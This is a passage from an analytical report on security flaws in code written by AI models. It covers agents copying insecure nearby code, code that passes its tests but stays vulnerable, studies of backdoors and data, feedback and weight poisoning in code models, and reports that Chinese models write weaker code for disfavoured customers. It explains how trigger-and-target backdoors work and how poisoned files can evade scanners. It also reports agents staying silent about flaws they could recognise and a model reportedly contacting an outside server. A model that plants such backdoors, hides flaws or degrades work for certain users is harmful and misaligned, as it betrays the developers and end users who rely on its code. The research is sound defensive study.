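The C and C++ results are much harder to dismiss. All five agents did worse when the surrounding code was insecure, by 25 to 49 points (35.4 on average). GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 91 of 100 runs when the surrounding code was secure and in 42 when it was insecure. Sun and colleagues think the effect is larger in these languages because the agent has to read the surrounding code to do the task.

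However, they chose these tasks partly because similar code existed nearby, so the average project may have less influence. They also counted a completion as functional as long as the project built. The tasks make no sense without the rest of the project, so there was no neutral condition for measuring how much of the gap comes from bad examples and how much from good ones.

Telling agents to follow the project's style widened the gap to between 39 and 55 points. Warning them about bugs in existing code, or reminding them about security in general, narrowed it to between 11 and 32 points. But on the backend tasks the warning also reduced the benefit of secure neighbouring code, so the agents seem to have relied less on all existing code, rather than avoiding only the insecure parts.

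The agents often had the knowledge to avoid these flaws. When Sun and colleagues had three of them review vulnerable code they had just written, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9 percent of cases on average. When asked in a separate conversation why they had written the code that way, they answered in 76.5 percent of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but here it agrees with the experiment. The agents seldom warned the user unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 11.8 percent of its vulnerable completions, Claude Opus 5 for 5.9 percent, and the other three agents for none.

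A coding model therefore has no single baseline rate, because the rate depends partly on the project. This complicates the distinction between accidental and planted flaws. Sun and colleagues did not study deliberate attacks, but they note that an attacker who planted vulnerable examples would exploit the same mechanism. The sample code in the portal project could have misled the agent just by leaving out the check, without any instruction in its comments.

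### Code that passes its tests and stays vulnerable

In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) call it a silent failure when an agent's code passes the available functional checks but is still insecure. They gave 150 security tasks to seven agent frameworks. In 85 of the tasks the agent had to write a secure version of insecure code, and in the other 65 it had to repair a known vulnerability from a real project. A static analysis tool and a scoring formula flagged 252 of the 1,030 usable results as suspicious. Manual review confirmed 170 of those, so about a third of the alarms were false.

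In 82 of the confirmed cases the agent left out a necessary protection, which Bai and colleagues call omission. One agent had to repair a program that passed outside text to the system's command line. It added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The tests passed because they used only harmless input. The portal's missing file-name check would also be an omission.

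In another 36 cases, which they call inadequacy, the agent added a defence that an attacker could get around. For example, one agent tried to prevent path traversal by comparing file paths as ordinary text, without considering how a computer interprets them. In the remaining 52 cases, which they call introduction, the repair created a new flaw, such as a password or signing key written into the code.

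Inadequate defences had the highest average risk score, at 17.7, compared with 10.7 for omissions and 8.0 for new flaws. The scores are only a rough guide because they are based on patterns in the code, not on working attacks. A partial defence can also mislead readers into assuming that the problem is solved.

The ratio of 170 to 1,030, about 17 percent, is not a baseline rate, because Bai and colleagues picked tasks to find different kinds of failure and every framework ran GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now well behind the best ones. The categories of failure, which describe how code can go wrong, are more likely than the percentages to carry over to newer models. An attacker who wanted a planted vulnerability to look accidental could imitate any of them.

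### What an attacker adds to a 20 percent baseline

Suppose a model writes 1,000 upload pages without any attack, and 200 of them (20 percent) are vulnerable. An attacker then steers the model, and 300 of the next 1,000 pages (30 percent) are vulnerable. The rate has risen by 10 percentage points, a relative increase of 50 percent.

If a researcher reported only the 30 percent, readers might blame the attacker for 200 flaws that the model would have written anyway. Assuming that steering never prevents a flaw, it caused 100 of the 300, so someone who found a single flawed page and blamed the attack would be wrong two times out of three. A tester would need roughly 300 pages with the steering and 300 without it for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference this size.

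The attack also has to reach the model. If it affects 1 percent of the upload pages that developers request, the overall rate rises only from 20 to 20.1 percent. This is the strongest argument for Swaelens's point that ordinary insecure code is the larger problem.

But as models improve, the same 10-point increase becomes larger relative to the baseline. With a baseline of 2 percent, it would multiply the number of flaws among the affected pages by six. Some models are already near that level in good conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the known flaw in all 100 runs when Sun and colleagues added a general security reminder and kept the surrounding code secure.

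### Why the place and type of flaw can matter more

All of these rates count a flaw on a page that only administrators can open the same as one that any stranger can reach. For example, the portal might have 50 functions where a security mistake is possible, of which strangers can reach only 2. If each function independently has a 20 percent chance of a flaw, the model writes 10 flawed functions on average. The chance that at least one of the two exposed functions is flawed is 1 − 0.8², or 36 percent.

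Suppose an attacker can make sure the upload page, one of those two, is flawed, while the total stays at 10. The measured rate is still 20 percent, so a benchmark would show no effect. But the attacker's chance of finding an exposed flaw has risen from 36 to 100 percent, and the attacker knows where it is.

The type of flaw also matters, since one might reveal a user's email address and another might let a stranger take over the server. Sun and colleagues provide some evidence that outside influence can affect which type an agent writes. Insecure neighbours mostly led agents to repeat the same class of weakness, and path traversal was one of the classes that increased most. Neighbours with unrelated weaknesses had little consistent effect.

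An attacker can sometimes predict accidental flaws too. Copilot got the archive task wrong every time. For 26 tasks in Bai and colleagues' experiment, at least three of the seven frameworks produced the same type of weakness, though this may be largely because they shared a model. When a model repeats a mistake this regularly, an attacker can look for it in finished software instead of planting one. Steering the model toward insecure code is worth the effort mainly where it would normally have written the security check.

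## Steering a model through its training data or weights

To make a coding model leave out a check it would normally write, an attacker can change what the model has learned. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss −log π(y | x), where x is a piece of code, y is the code that follows it in the training data, and π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to y after x. This makes y more probable in that context, whether or not y is secure. If enough training files save uploads without checking the file name, the model becomes more likely to do the same when a developer starts an upload page.

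Suppose the training data contains 1,000 upload pages that all include the check, and an attacker adds 100 that don't. A model that reproduced these frequencies would omit the check on about 9 percent of upload pages (100 out of 1,100). The attacker could also put one company's copyright notice in all 100 insecure pages. If only 5 of the secure pages contain that notice, the model would omit the check on about 95 percent of pages with the notice (100 out of 105) and on none without it. The notice is then a trigger, and the model is backdoored. Real models generalise from examples instead of counting them, so the effect is usually weaker and spreads to some pages without the trigger.

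An attack can also work without a trigger. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks in which the model misbehaves on every input of a chosen kind, such as all upload pages. These attacks affect more people, but the model maker's security tests are more likely to reveal them than a well-made backdoor, which stays hidden unless a test happens to include its trigger.

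Fendley and colleagues also distinguish data poisoning, in which someone else trains a model on the attacker's examples, from model poisoning, in which the attacker trains the model and then hands it over. An attacker who does the training can use as much poisoned data as the attack needs, so results for the two are hard to compare.

### Where poisoned data can enter

A coding model usually goes through several rounds of training. In pretraining, it learns to continue text and code from a very large collection, much of it from public websites. Its maker or another company may then fine-tune it on a smaller collection. Some makers also train it on feedback, including upvotes and downvotes from ordinary users, so that it is more likely to give answers people prefer.

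Poisoned pretraining data could affect every product built on the model, but later training may weaken what the model learned from it. Poisoning a fine-tuning set affects only the models trained on that set, but a few poisoned files make up a larger share of it than they would of pretraining data. An attacker can poison feedback with just an ordinary account at a company that trains on its users' votes.

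### Getting insecure code past the model maker

In 2021, Schuster and others poisoned two code-completion systems, one of them based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The systems learned to suggest insecure settings such as ECB, an encryption mode that can leave patterns in the original data visible. The researchers could also limit the attack to particular developers or repositories. However, the poisoned files contained the insecure code in plain view. *Covertly Poisoning Code-Suggestion Models* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) recreated the attack for a different weakness, and a static analysis tool with an existing rule found every poisoned file.

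Aghakhani and colleagues then showed that poisoned files could get past such a scan. One of their attacks kept the insecure code out of the executable part of the file, which is what scanners examine. Another, TrojanPuzzle, never showed the model the complete insecure code.

Researchers poisoned 0.2 percent of the data used to fine-tune a 350-million-parameter model, then asked it for ten suggestions per prompt. With TrojanPuzzle, which hides the insecure code in the training data, at least one of the ten was insecure for 20 percent of the prompts, compared with 42 percent when the code was in plain view. Hiding the code made the poison harder to find, but also harder for the model to learn.

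Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* that deleting comments from training data also deletes any poison hidden in them. Their method, CodeBreaker, disguises flaws so that scanners miss them, and keeps the poison in the working code, where deleting comments doesn't remove it.

The disguise did not make the attack less effective. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model on 80,000 files, of which 160 were poisoned. After one pass through the data, 178 of 400 suggestions contained the disguised flaw when the trigger was present, compared with 2 of 400 without the trigger. Undisguised poison produced 154 insecure suggestions in the same test.

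The researchers had made up that trigger sentence, and a developer would be unlikely to write it by chance. When they instead used a line of code that web developers often write as the trigger, the model produced the flaw in 157 of 400 suggestions with the trigger and 32 of 400 without it. A realistic trigger therefore reaches more victims but makes the backdoor easier to notice.

The way researchers count successes can make an attack look stronger than it is. In Yan and colleagues' test of TrojanPuzzle, the model gave at least one insecure suggestion for 8 of 40 prompts, or 20 percent. But only 14 of its 400 suggestions were insecure, so a developer who accepted one at random would have had a 3.5 percent chance of getting the flaw.

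The share of poisoned data can also understate an attack's influence on a particular task. The 160 poisoned files were only 0.2 percent of the training set, but few of the other files dealt with the same programming task. In the collection that supplied the clean files, 536 of 432,243 used the relevant web function, so a random sample of 80,000 would contain about 100 of them. The poisoned files included 140 insecure examples, which would make up more than half of the fine-tuning examples for that task. The same number of poisoned files might have much less effect on a more common task.

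### A general account of trigger and target

*Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2025) describes these attacks in a common form, with each defined by a trigger and a map. The trigger is a pattern that already appears in the targeted developers' code, because they will not add one to help the attacker. The map M takes a token t_o in the trigger to a token t_b in the insecure code, so that M(t_o) = t_b. If the model learns this rule, it can produce insecure code that never appeared in full in its training data.

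In this scheme, the attack by Schuster and others has a trigger but no map. TrojanPuzzle uses the identity map, M(t) = t, so it needs a trigger that shares a token with the insecure code. Rubel and colleagues found no suitable trigger of this kind for four of the seven weaknesses they studied. They removed the restriction by letting M connect different tokens, so an attacker can in principle combine any trigger with any weakness.

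The attacks' success varied with the type of flaw and the size of the model. Rubel and colleagues fine-tuned models with 350 million, 2 billion and 6 billion parameters on data that was 2 percent poisoned. The trigger was a licence notice found in 0.13 percent of the training files. For path traversal, the flaw in the portal's upload page, between 64 and 77 percent of suggestions were insecure with the trigger and 6 or 7 percent without it. An attack that made the model choose weak encryption reached 69 percent on the 2-billion-parameter model but had almost no effect on the largest one. Attempts to plant cross-site scripting (which lets an attacker run code in another user's browser) and weak password protection failed at every size.

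An attacker therefore can't count on planting whichever flaw would be most useful. Rubel and colleagues suspect the difficulty depends partly on how often the relevant library appears in the training data and whether the insecure version is an unusual way to do a common task.

### Teaching a model an insecure habit by voting

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can only write prompts and vote on the answers. Because the votes apply to text the model wrote, the attacker cannot submit an insecure program directly. The attacker instead asks the model to choose at random between a secure and an insecure answer, and upvotes the insecure one when it appears. When the company trains the model on these votes, the model becomes more likely to give the insecure answer, even to developers who ask an ordinary question.

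Because the model chooses at random, it sometimes writes the insecure answer, which the attacker can then upvote. If it always wrote that answer, an upvote would hardly change its behaviour.

Hillel and colleagues simulated the votes and the later training to teach a model to switch off certificate checking, which a program uses to confirm that it has reached the right server. They trained Zephyr-7B-beta, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated answers, of which 10 percent were poisoned. Afterwards, the model switched off the check in 60 percent of its answers to open-ended coding requests and chose the insecure version in 53 percent of questions that offered two options. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

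The votes may not have caused all of those insecure answers, since small models also write insecure code without an attack. The 53 percent figure is also close to what guessing would produce, although a model that consistently favored secure code would score far lower.

Insecure code was easier to plant than false facts. When Hillel and colleagues tried to train the model to treat an imaginary animal as real, its open-ended answers still reflected its earlier training, even when 40 percent of the 5,000 training examples were poisoned. They suggest that strengthening a behaviour the model already has is easier than teaching it something new. This would help someone planting vulnerabilities, because models have already been trained on many insecure ways to write common programs.

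The result also depends on how the company trains on votes. Hillel and colleagues mainly used KTO, which learns from separate upvotes and downvotes. With KTO, the model chose the false statement about the imaginary animal in 51 to 65 percent of multiple-choice questions. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, they reported only 11 percent. When they tested whether GPT-5 would go along with the random choice, it gave the attacker's answer 43 percent of the time. They did not train GPT-5 on votes, so this shows only that the first step can work on a much stronger model.

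### How many poisoned examples are enough

Hillel and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the training set, so adding ordinary examples does not necessarily dilute the poison. In a test with false financial news, they mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 ordinary ones. The model then chose the false answer 73 percent of the time, up from 34 percent before the attack.

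A 2025 study by Souly and others, a collaboration that included Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, examined poisoned training documents. In its main experiment, about 250 of these documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger models trained on far more clean text. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish, not vulnerable code, when the trigger appeared.

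Producing gibberish is much simpler to learn than planting a vulnerability, because the same kind of response works everywhere, while a vulnerability has to fit the surrounding program and leave it working. The figure of 250 therefore doesn't show how many files an attacker would need to get a model to plant a particular flaw.

Still, there is a plausible reason for the number of poisoned examples to matter more than their share of the training data. Hillel and colleagues suggest that most clean examples have nothing to do with the behaviour the attacker is teaching, so they do little to counteract it. In the portal example, a million extra files about weather forecasts would not teach the model to check the names of uploaded files, but extra examples of secure upload pages might. If so, a model maker who wants to dilute the poison would need to add secure examples of the same task.

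### Models that arrive already poisoned

An attacker who publishes a modified open-weight model doesn't have to get anything into another company's training data. BadSeek's maker reported training the model, which writes backdoors and which Schneier drew attention to, over a weekend. This one person's demonstration is evidence that such an attack can take little effort, but it is weaker evidence of how many developers the attack would fool.

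Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *Poison with Style*, provide much more detailed evidence. Their trigger is the layout of the developer's code, such as its spacing and line breaks. Many programmers use a tool that formats their code automatically, so the trigger appears without the attacker touching the prompt. Among the popular Python projects whose rules Tran and colleagues reviewed, 68 percent enforced a code style.

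The attacker wants a model that maximises the sum

Pr(vulnerable | trigger style) + Pr(not vulnerable | other style).

Tran and colleagues trained the model for this in two rounds. It first learned to recognise five layouts from about 100,000 real scripts. It then trained on 13,638 to 32,706 examples for a particular weakness, half of them poisoned. The other half taught it to write secure code when the trigger was absent.

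The main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and the trigger was the code layout produced by the formatter Yapf. Each weakness had its own poisoned version of the model, tested on real scripts where that weakness could plausibly occur.

| Weakness | Vulnerable with trigger | Vulnerable without trigger | Original model on the triggered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation (CWE-20) | 90.9% | 5.8% | 3.4% |
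| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 64.8% | 5.4% | 3.5% |
| Operating-system command injection (CWE-78) | 80.9% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 95.2% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 35.3% | 1.1% | 4.2% |

The formatting itself did not cause the flaws, because the original model rarely wrote them when given the same layout (last column). On 1,000 scripts chosen without regard to the weakness, the poisoned models wrote the flaws less often, with rates ranging from 1 percent for SQL injection to 83 percent for cross-site scripting.

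The attack also worked on Llama3.3-70B-Instruct. On a set of generated scripts, the poisoned version wrote code with improper input validation 95.4 percent of the time with the trigger and 4.0 percent without it. In a similar test on the Qwen model, the rate stayed at 94.9 percent even with added instructions to write secure code.

The poisoned models got worse at ordinary programming. The original Qwen model solved 85.4 percent of the problems in HumanEval, a standard coding test, while the poisoned versions solved between 73.8 and 82.9 percent. The abstract reports a loss of less than 5 percent for the version with improper input validation, but that version fell by 5.4 percentage points on HumanEval and 6.9 on another test. An attacker who advertises a poisoned model as a good one has to find users who don't compare it closely with the original.

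Tran and colleagues counted flaws with CodeQL, the static analysis tool that Pearce and colleagues used on Copilot, so they counted only flaws that CodeQL can find. A company that ran the same checks on its finished code would have a good chance of catching these flaws.

The attack also seems to have required control over the training. When Tran and colleagues mixed the poisoned examples with the ordinary scripts in a single round of training, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote vulnerable code no more often than before. Some of the before-and-after figures are identical, which is surprising after any fine-tuning, so the test needs repeating. If the result holds, code layout may be too subtle a trigger for an attacker who can only add files to someone else's training data.

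### What has to go right outside the laboratory

A data poisoner first has to get files into a training set. Rubel and colleagues put the price of a GitHub star at around $2. They note that 600 stars, which would cost about $1,200, can be enough for a crawler to collect a project. They also note that some public collections of training code require no stars. A model maker may still filter the files out.

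Removing near-duplicates is a common way to clean training data, and Rubel and colleagues had made their poisoned files by copying 40 originals many times. When they used more varied files, insecure suggestions fell from 64 to 46 percent for path traversal but stayed at 57 percent for weak encryption. Removing duplicates would therefore make some attacks harder without preventing them.

The poisoned behaviour also has to survive any later training, and the evidence on this conflicts. Tran and colleagues trained a poisoned 7-billion-parameter model on about 8,000 secure scripts. With the trigger, its rate of vulnerable code fell from 72 to 60 percent for SQL injection and did not fall for improper input validation. Rubel and colleagues removed the least active 4 percent of neurons from a much smaller model and then trained it on 3 gigabytes of clean code. Its rate of insecure suggestions for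 path traversal fell from 64 to 7 percent, about the same rate as without the trigger.

The two experiments used different attacks and different repairs, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most. A company that lightly adapts a downloaded model probably can't count on removing a backdoor by accident. Neither experiment tested the much longer training that a large AI company gives its commercial models.

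Finally, the trigger has to reach the model when the intended victim is using it. Licence notices usually appear at the top of a file, but Rubel and colleagues tested models that could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. So they placed the trigger within 150 lines of the insecure code, even where a real notice would be further away. This is less of an obstacle with newer models, which can read much more text, if the coding assistant includes the top of the file in what it sends to the model.

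A code layout runs through the whole file, so it avoids this problem, but it is a poor way to single out one company because anyone who uses the same formatter and the poisoned model could get the flaw. A company name would select victims more precisely if it appears in their code, but an attacker who can't read a private project has to guess what its files contain.

Most of the evidence for poisoning through data or votes comes from small models. Aghakhani and colleagues tested models with up to 2.7 billion parameters, and Rubel and colleagues went up to 6 billion. Yan and colleagues used models with 350 million parameters in their main tests, and Hillel and colleagues used 7 billion. Tran and colleagues' experiments with 32 and 70 billion parameters are stronger evidence that capable models can carry a backdoor, but the attacker did the training in those experiments. None of these experiments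 planted a chosen vulnerability in a large commercial model by adding files to its training data, though such an attack remains plausible.

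## Do some suppliers' models write weaker code for some users?

A company that trains its own model could train it to write weaker code whenever a particular customer's name appears. Between November 2025 and October 2026, three companies published tests in which Chinese models already in use wrote less secure code for people and organisations the Chinese government disfavours. When the first figures came out, Helen Toner of CSET said people had worried about this "largely without evidence", according to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*.

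### DeepSeek-R1 and a control system in Tibet

DeepSeek-R1 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Researchers at the US security company CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks for the model and used one sentence of the system prompt to tell it whom the code was for (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025). They wrote 121 versions of that sentence, most of which combined a type of organisation with a place or group. They sent each version with each task five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. They ran the model themselves, so filters on DeepSeek's service could not have affected the answers. They used another language model to grade the code.

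With no customer named, 19 percent of the answers were vulnerable, compared with 27.2 percent when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is a rise of 8.2 percentage points, or about 43 percent in relative terms (8.2 ÷ 19). CrowdStrike calls it "almost 50%" in one place and "up to 50%" in another. VentureBeat's headline, *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers*, presents the figure as a rise in the number of bugs, not in the share of vulnerable answers, and describes the model as injecting them.

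Part of the rise may be unrelated to Tibet. CrowdStrike had earlier told the Washington Post, in figures Tom's Hardware repeats, that 22.8 percent of the code for an industrial control system was flawed when the prompt named no place. If this figure and the one for Tibet come from the same runs, adding Tibet raised the rate by only 4.4 points, and the words "industrial control system" account for the rest of the rise.

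In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Lawfare, 2025), Uren suspected CrowdStrike of "cherry-picking particularly egregious results". CrowdStrike gave the rate for one very specific customer, and Uren assumed that the results for Taiwan, Hong Kong and other Tibetan customers were less striking.

The number of comparisons makes this a serious objection. Each version of the sentence produced 250 answers, so the headline result is about 68 vulnerable answers against 48. A single comparison would show a gap that large by chance about 3 percent of the time. But CrowdStrike could compare 120 versions with the baseline, and about six would pass the usual 5 percent threshold even if the customer made no difference. The 4.4-point gap would not pass that threshold even if it were the only comparison.

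CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China), Uyghurs and Tibet had statistically significant effects. These results would be much better evidence than one sentence about Tibet if CrowdStrike pooled them for each group across many types of organisation, but it did not publish the pooled rates.

The researchers also asked for a website for a Uyghur community, combining several politically sensitive terms in the request. The model built a working site but left out the login check, so anyone could open the admin page. Every repetition had severe flaws. A similar site for football fans had milder flaws, though CrowdStrike describes this difference without measuring it.

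CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably did not train the model to write insecure code. It suggests the cause is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour also changes how it behaves elsewhere. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". If DeepSeek trained the model to follow them, the model may have learned to associate certain groups with something bad, which may have affected the code it wrote for them.

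Others drew harsher conclusions. The policy institute FDD (2025) presented the result as part of a growing threat of "adversarial influence and cyber espionage". Uren reports that the Republican congressman Darin LaHood cited it as evidence that the Chinese Communist Party would use "any tool at its disposal" against the United States. Uren thought this went beyond what the technical result justified.

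### A failed replication

A group in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, tried several times to reproduce the DeepSeek-R1 result and could not. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by gersonkroiz, describes the attempts, including one with a much more provocative prompt about a water-treatment supplier that promoted Falun Gong.

The group's baseline rate of insecure code was 85 percent, compared with CrowdStrike's 19. A rate that high can rise only a little, so a relative increase of 43 percent was impossible. The tasks may have been too hard, or the grading model too strict, although a commenter who read some of the answers agreed that the code was insecure. The group had no security background and had to guess at details that CrowdStrike left out. Its result is therefore weak evidence against the effect, but it shows that other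 researchers can't easily check CrowdStrike's claim from what the company published.

### Booz Allen's test of five models

In June 2026 the US government contractor Booz Allen Hamilton published *What's in America's Code?*, which compares four Chinese models and one American model in more than 2,800 trials. The main result compares the code each model wrote when no customer was named with the code it wrote for a US government agency.

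| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US agency | Refusals on China-related US government tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −18% | 2% |

Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* points out that Kimi K2.5 also had the best overall vulnerability score of the five models, ahead of the American one. Booz Allen (2026) nevertheless announced in its press release that three of the four Chinese models wrote "significantly more vulnerable code". That description fits Qwen3-Coder much better than DeepSeek, whose figure was 5 percent.

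Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose, and calls the results a snapshot from a single experiment. It still recommends banning the Chinese models from US government and critical infrastructure work. Help Net Security notes that Booz Allen sells AI evaluation services. The four Chinese developers did not respond when Fox News asked for comment.

The technical appendix to Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* reports 3,389 runs, of which only 1,016 received a vulnerability score. With five models and 27 descriptions of the customer, there were on average at most seven or eight scored answers per combination. Some combinations may have had many more, but the headline percentages come without sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to know how much of the 130 percent would reappear in a second run.

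Some of the appendix's claims about refusals are also hard to reconcile. Booz Allen wrote pairs of requests that differed only in whether they concerned China or Russia. It says every Chinese model refused the China version "in all cases" and complied with the Russia version. Yet its chart shows that DeepSeek refused 8 percent of China-related tasks.

### Hirundo's test of Qwen3-Coder

*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) describes a more careful experiment by Hirundo, a company that modifies AI models to remove unwanted behaviour. Hirundo sells this service to organisations that use open-weight models, so it profits if they believe the unmodified models are unsafe.

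Hirundo had a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder repeatedly build the same web service, changing only the customer. The service let users sign up, log in and store a secret. The task came from BaxBench, so the researchers could test each finished service by attacking it instead of having another model assess the code. The model built 190 services for each named customer and 380 for neutral ones, half of them for a football fan club and half for no particular customer. A smaller set of prompts, 70 per customer description, also asked for secure code.

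*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, gives the underlying rates.

| Customer | Compared with | What Hirundo counted | Result | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US defence contractor | Chinese defence contractor | At least one attack worked | 70% against 59% | 19% |
| Hong Kong democracy group | Neutral customer | Any user could read everyone's secrets | Nearly half against about a third | 28% |
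| US defence contractor, with a request for secure code | Neutral customer, with the same request | At least one attack worked | 74% against 59% | 27% |

Hirundo's statistical tests suggest that none of the three gaps is likely to be chance. However, each row uses a different comparison. Four kinds of customer and two kinds of flaw allow 12 comparisons, and adding a request for secure code allows more. Hirundo's headline results are three of these. They leave out the comparison closest to Booz Allen's, which is the US contractor against a neutral customer under the ordinary prompt. Hirundo also chose this task because it had shown the clearest gap among 11 tasks in a small trial. The effect may be real for this task but much smaller for most others.

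Hirundo then changed the model's weights to remove what it calls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. The three gaps were no longer statistically significant, and Luria says this proves that the weakness is in the weights. In one sense that was already clear, because Hirundo ran the model itself and nothing else was writing the code. But the result doesn't establish that political training caused the gaps, because any additional training can change how a model responds to a prompt. To show that removing the political content closed them, Hirundo would need to compare the changed model with a copy that had received the same amount of unrelated training.

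The only significant gap that remained was between the US contractor and a neutral customer. Hirundo interprets this to mean that the modified model reacts to the type of organisation rather than the country. By 1 November 2026, the anoni.net community had found no independent replication and no response from the Qwen team.

Luria also describes the two earlier studies as early evidence of backdoors. But CrowdStrike thought deliberate training to write weaker code was unlikely, and Booz Allen reported seeing no model insert a backdoor.

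### Why a customer's name might change the code

Some of the evidence fits poorly with deliberate sabotage, which would give an intelligence service weaker software in the places it most wants to enter. A competent saboteur would want the victim to install the code, but DeepSeek-R1 refused 45 percent of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, and in one of CrowdStrike's examples its flawed answer for a Tibetan financial institution wasn't valid code. The studies' results also differ on who gets the worst treatment. According to Tom's Hardware, CrowdStrike's most secure results were for American customers, while Booz Allen found the opposite tendency in newer models. A coordinated policy would presumably have produced a more consistent pattern, though one company acting alone might not have.

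CrowdStrike's suggestion that the weaker code is a side effect of political training fits the Tibetan and Uyghur results better. *R1dacted* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 censored its answers on sensitive topics much more often than DeepSeek-V3, a model that contributed to its training. Researchers could test whether V3 also has a smaller gap in code security, as it should if CrowdStrike is right. The Booz Allen results support the suggestion less. MiniMax refused sensitive tasks most often, but Qwen3-Coder had the largest gap, and Kimi had no gap despite refusing a third of those tasks.

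Another possibility is partial refusal, where a model that has learned to refuse certain requests complies but does the job badly. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek-R1 refused 61 percent of requests for the Islamic State and that 42.1 percent of the code it wrote for the group was flawed, well above the rate for Tibet. Many governments besides China's oppose the Islamic State, so the fact that it had the highest rate suggests that the model writes worse code for any customer it has learned not to help. Booz Allen found one case in which MiniMax cited a rule against military work in its written reasoning, then produced the code anyway, with calls to six packages that don't exist. That is only one case, and the task itself was military. Partial refusal also doesn't explain Hirundo's result well, because both contractors in that comparison worked in defence.

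Models may also react to any description of the customer, political or not. Claude Opus 4.6, an American model, also changed its output, writing more secure code when Booz Allen mentioned a US agency. A prompt about a defence contractor might lead a model to write a more elaborate program, with more places to make a mistake. Tom's Hardware mentions a related theory that models were trained on more and better code from American projects than from Tibetan ones. Neither theory requires anyone to have trained the model politically.

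Some of the gaps may also be due to chance, most plausibly CrowdStrike's figure for Tibet and the 5 percent change in DeepSeek V4-Pro. Chance is a less plausible explanation for Hirundo's results, but the choice of task and comparisons makes them look stronger than they are.

A test by the Canadian AI company Cohere in October 2026 led to a similar argument about intent. The Indian Express' *Alibaba's AI model tried to 'secretly' reach China server* reports that a Qwen model tried to send placeholder text to a server in Beijing during a security exercise. Outside researchers suggested that Alibaba had probably trained the model on practice tasks that stored files on the company's servers, so the model repeated that behavior.

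### A test that could separate the explanations

In a better experiment, the researchers would preregister their work by publishing their prompts, comparisons and scoring rules before running anything, so that they couldn't pick the most striking of 120 results afterwards. They would pair each politically sensitive customer with a neutral one that matches it in everything else. For example, they could pair a bank in Tibet with a bank in Bolivia, and a Hong Kong democracy group with a democracy group in a country that Chinese politics rarely touches. The descriptions would be equally long and wouldn't mention security. In some of Booz Allen's tests, the American developer's description mentioned strict security standards and the neutral one didn't.

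The researchers would give the same prompts to Chinese and Western models, and score the code by attacking the running program, as Hirundo did. They would also need many more runs. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 19 to 27.2 percent in one planned comparison, they would need about 410 answers on each side. For the smaller rise from 22.8 to 27.2 percent, they would need about 1,500 on each side. The answers should cover many different tasks, because answers to the same request tend to resemble one another.

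If the Tibetan and Bolivian banks got equally weak code, the cause would be sensitivity to unusual customers in general. A gap that appeared only in Chinese models, and only for politically sensitive names, would support the political-training explanation. If the cause were partial refusal, the flaws should be concentrated among customers whose requests the model often refuses, and Western models should also write weaker code for groups they have learned not to help. If the result were due to chance, it would disappear in new runs.

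Even this experiment could not distinguish deliberate sabotage from an accidental effect of political training, because both could produce the same code. To tell the two apart, investigators would need the training data, internal documents or testimony from someone who worked on the model.

### China's warning about Claude Code

American suppliers have also come under suspicion. In July 2026 China's National Vulnerability Database, which is affiliated with the industry ministry, warned of a "security backdoor" in some versions of Claude Code. CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* reports that the alleged backdoor could send users' locations and identifying details to Anthropic without their consent. Alibaba had already told employees that it would ban the tool from 10 July.

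Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Claude Code, had responded on X the week before, when the allegations first appeared in the technology press. He called the feature an experiment that began in March to stop unauthorised resellers and prevent distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers. He said the team had since found stronger protections and that the next day's release should remove the feature.

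This complaint was about data that the tool sent to its maker. The Chinese agency did not claim that Claude wrote flawed code for Chinese users, so the episode is not a counterpart to the CrowdStrike, Booz Allen or Hirundo results. The agency's advice, which also dealt only with the data, was to uninstall the tool or install a version without the feature, and to watch network traffic.

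## Steering a model through the text it reads

An attacker who has no part in a model's training can still choose some of the text it reads while it works. This leaves the model unchanged, so downloading a clean copy doesn't help. The attacker has to put text where the victim's assistant will read it, and that text has to change the code the assistant writes.

| Where the text is | Who can write there | How long it lasts | What the developer can see |
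|---|---|---|---|
| Comment in shared or imported code | Contributors to the project or to a library it uses, and authors of snippets that developers paste in | Until someone deletes the comment | The comment, if anyone opens the file |
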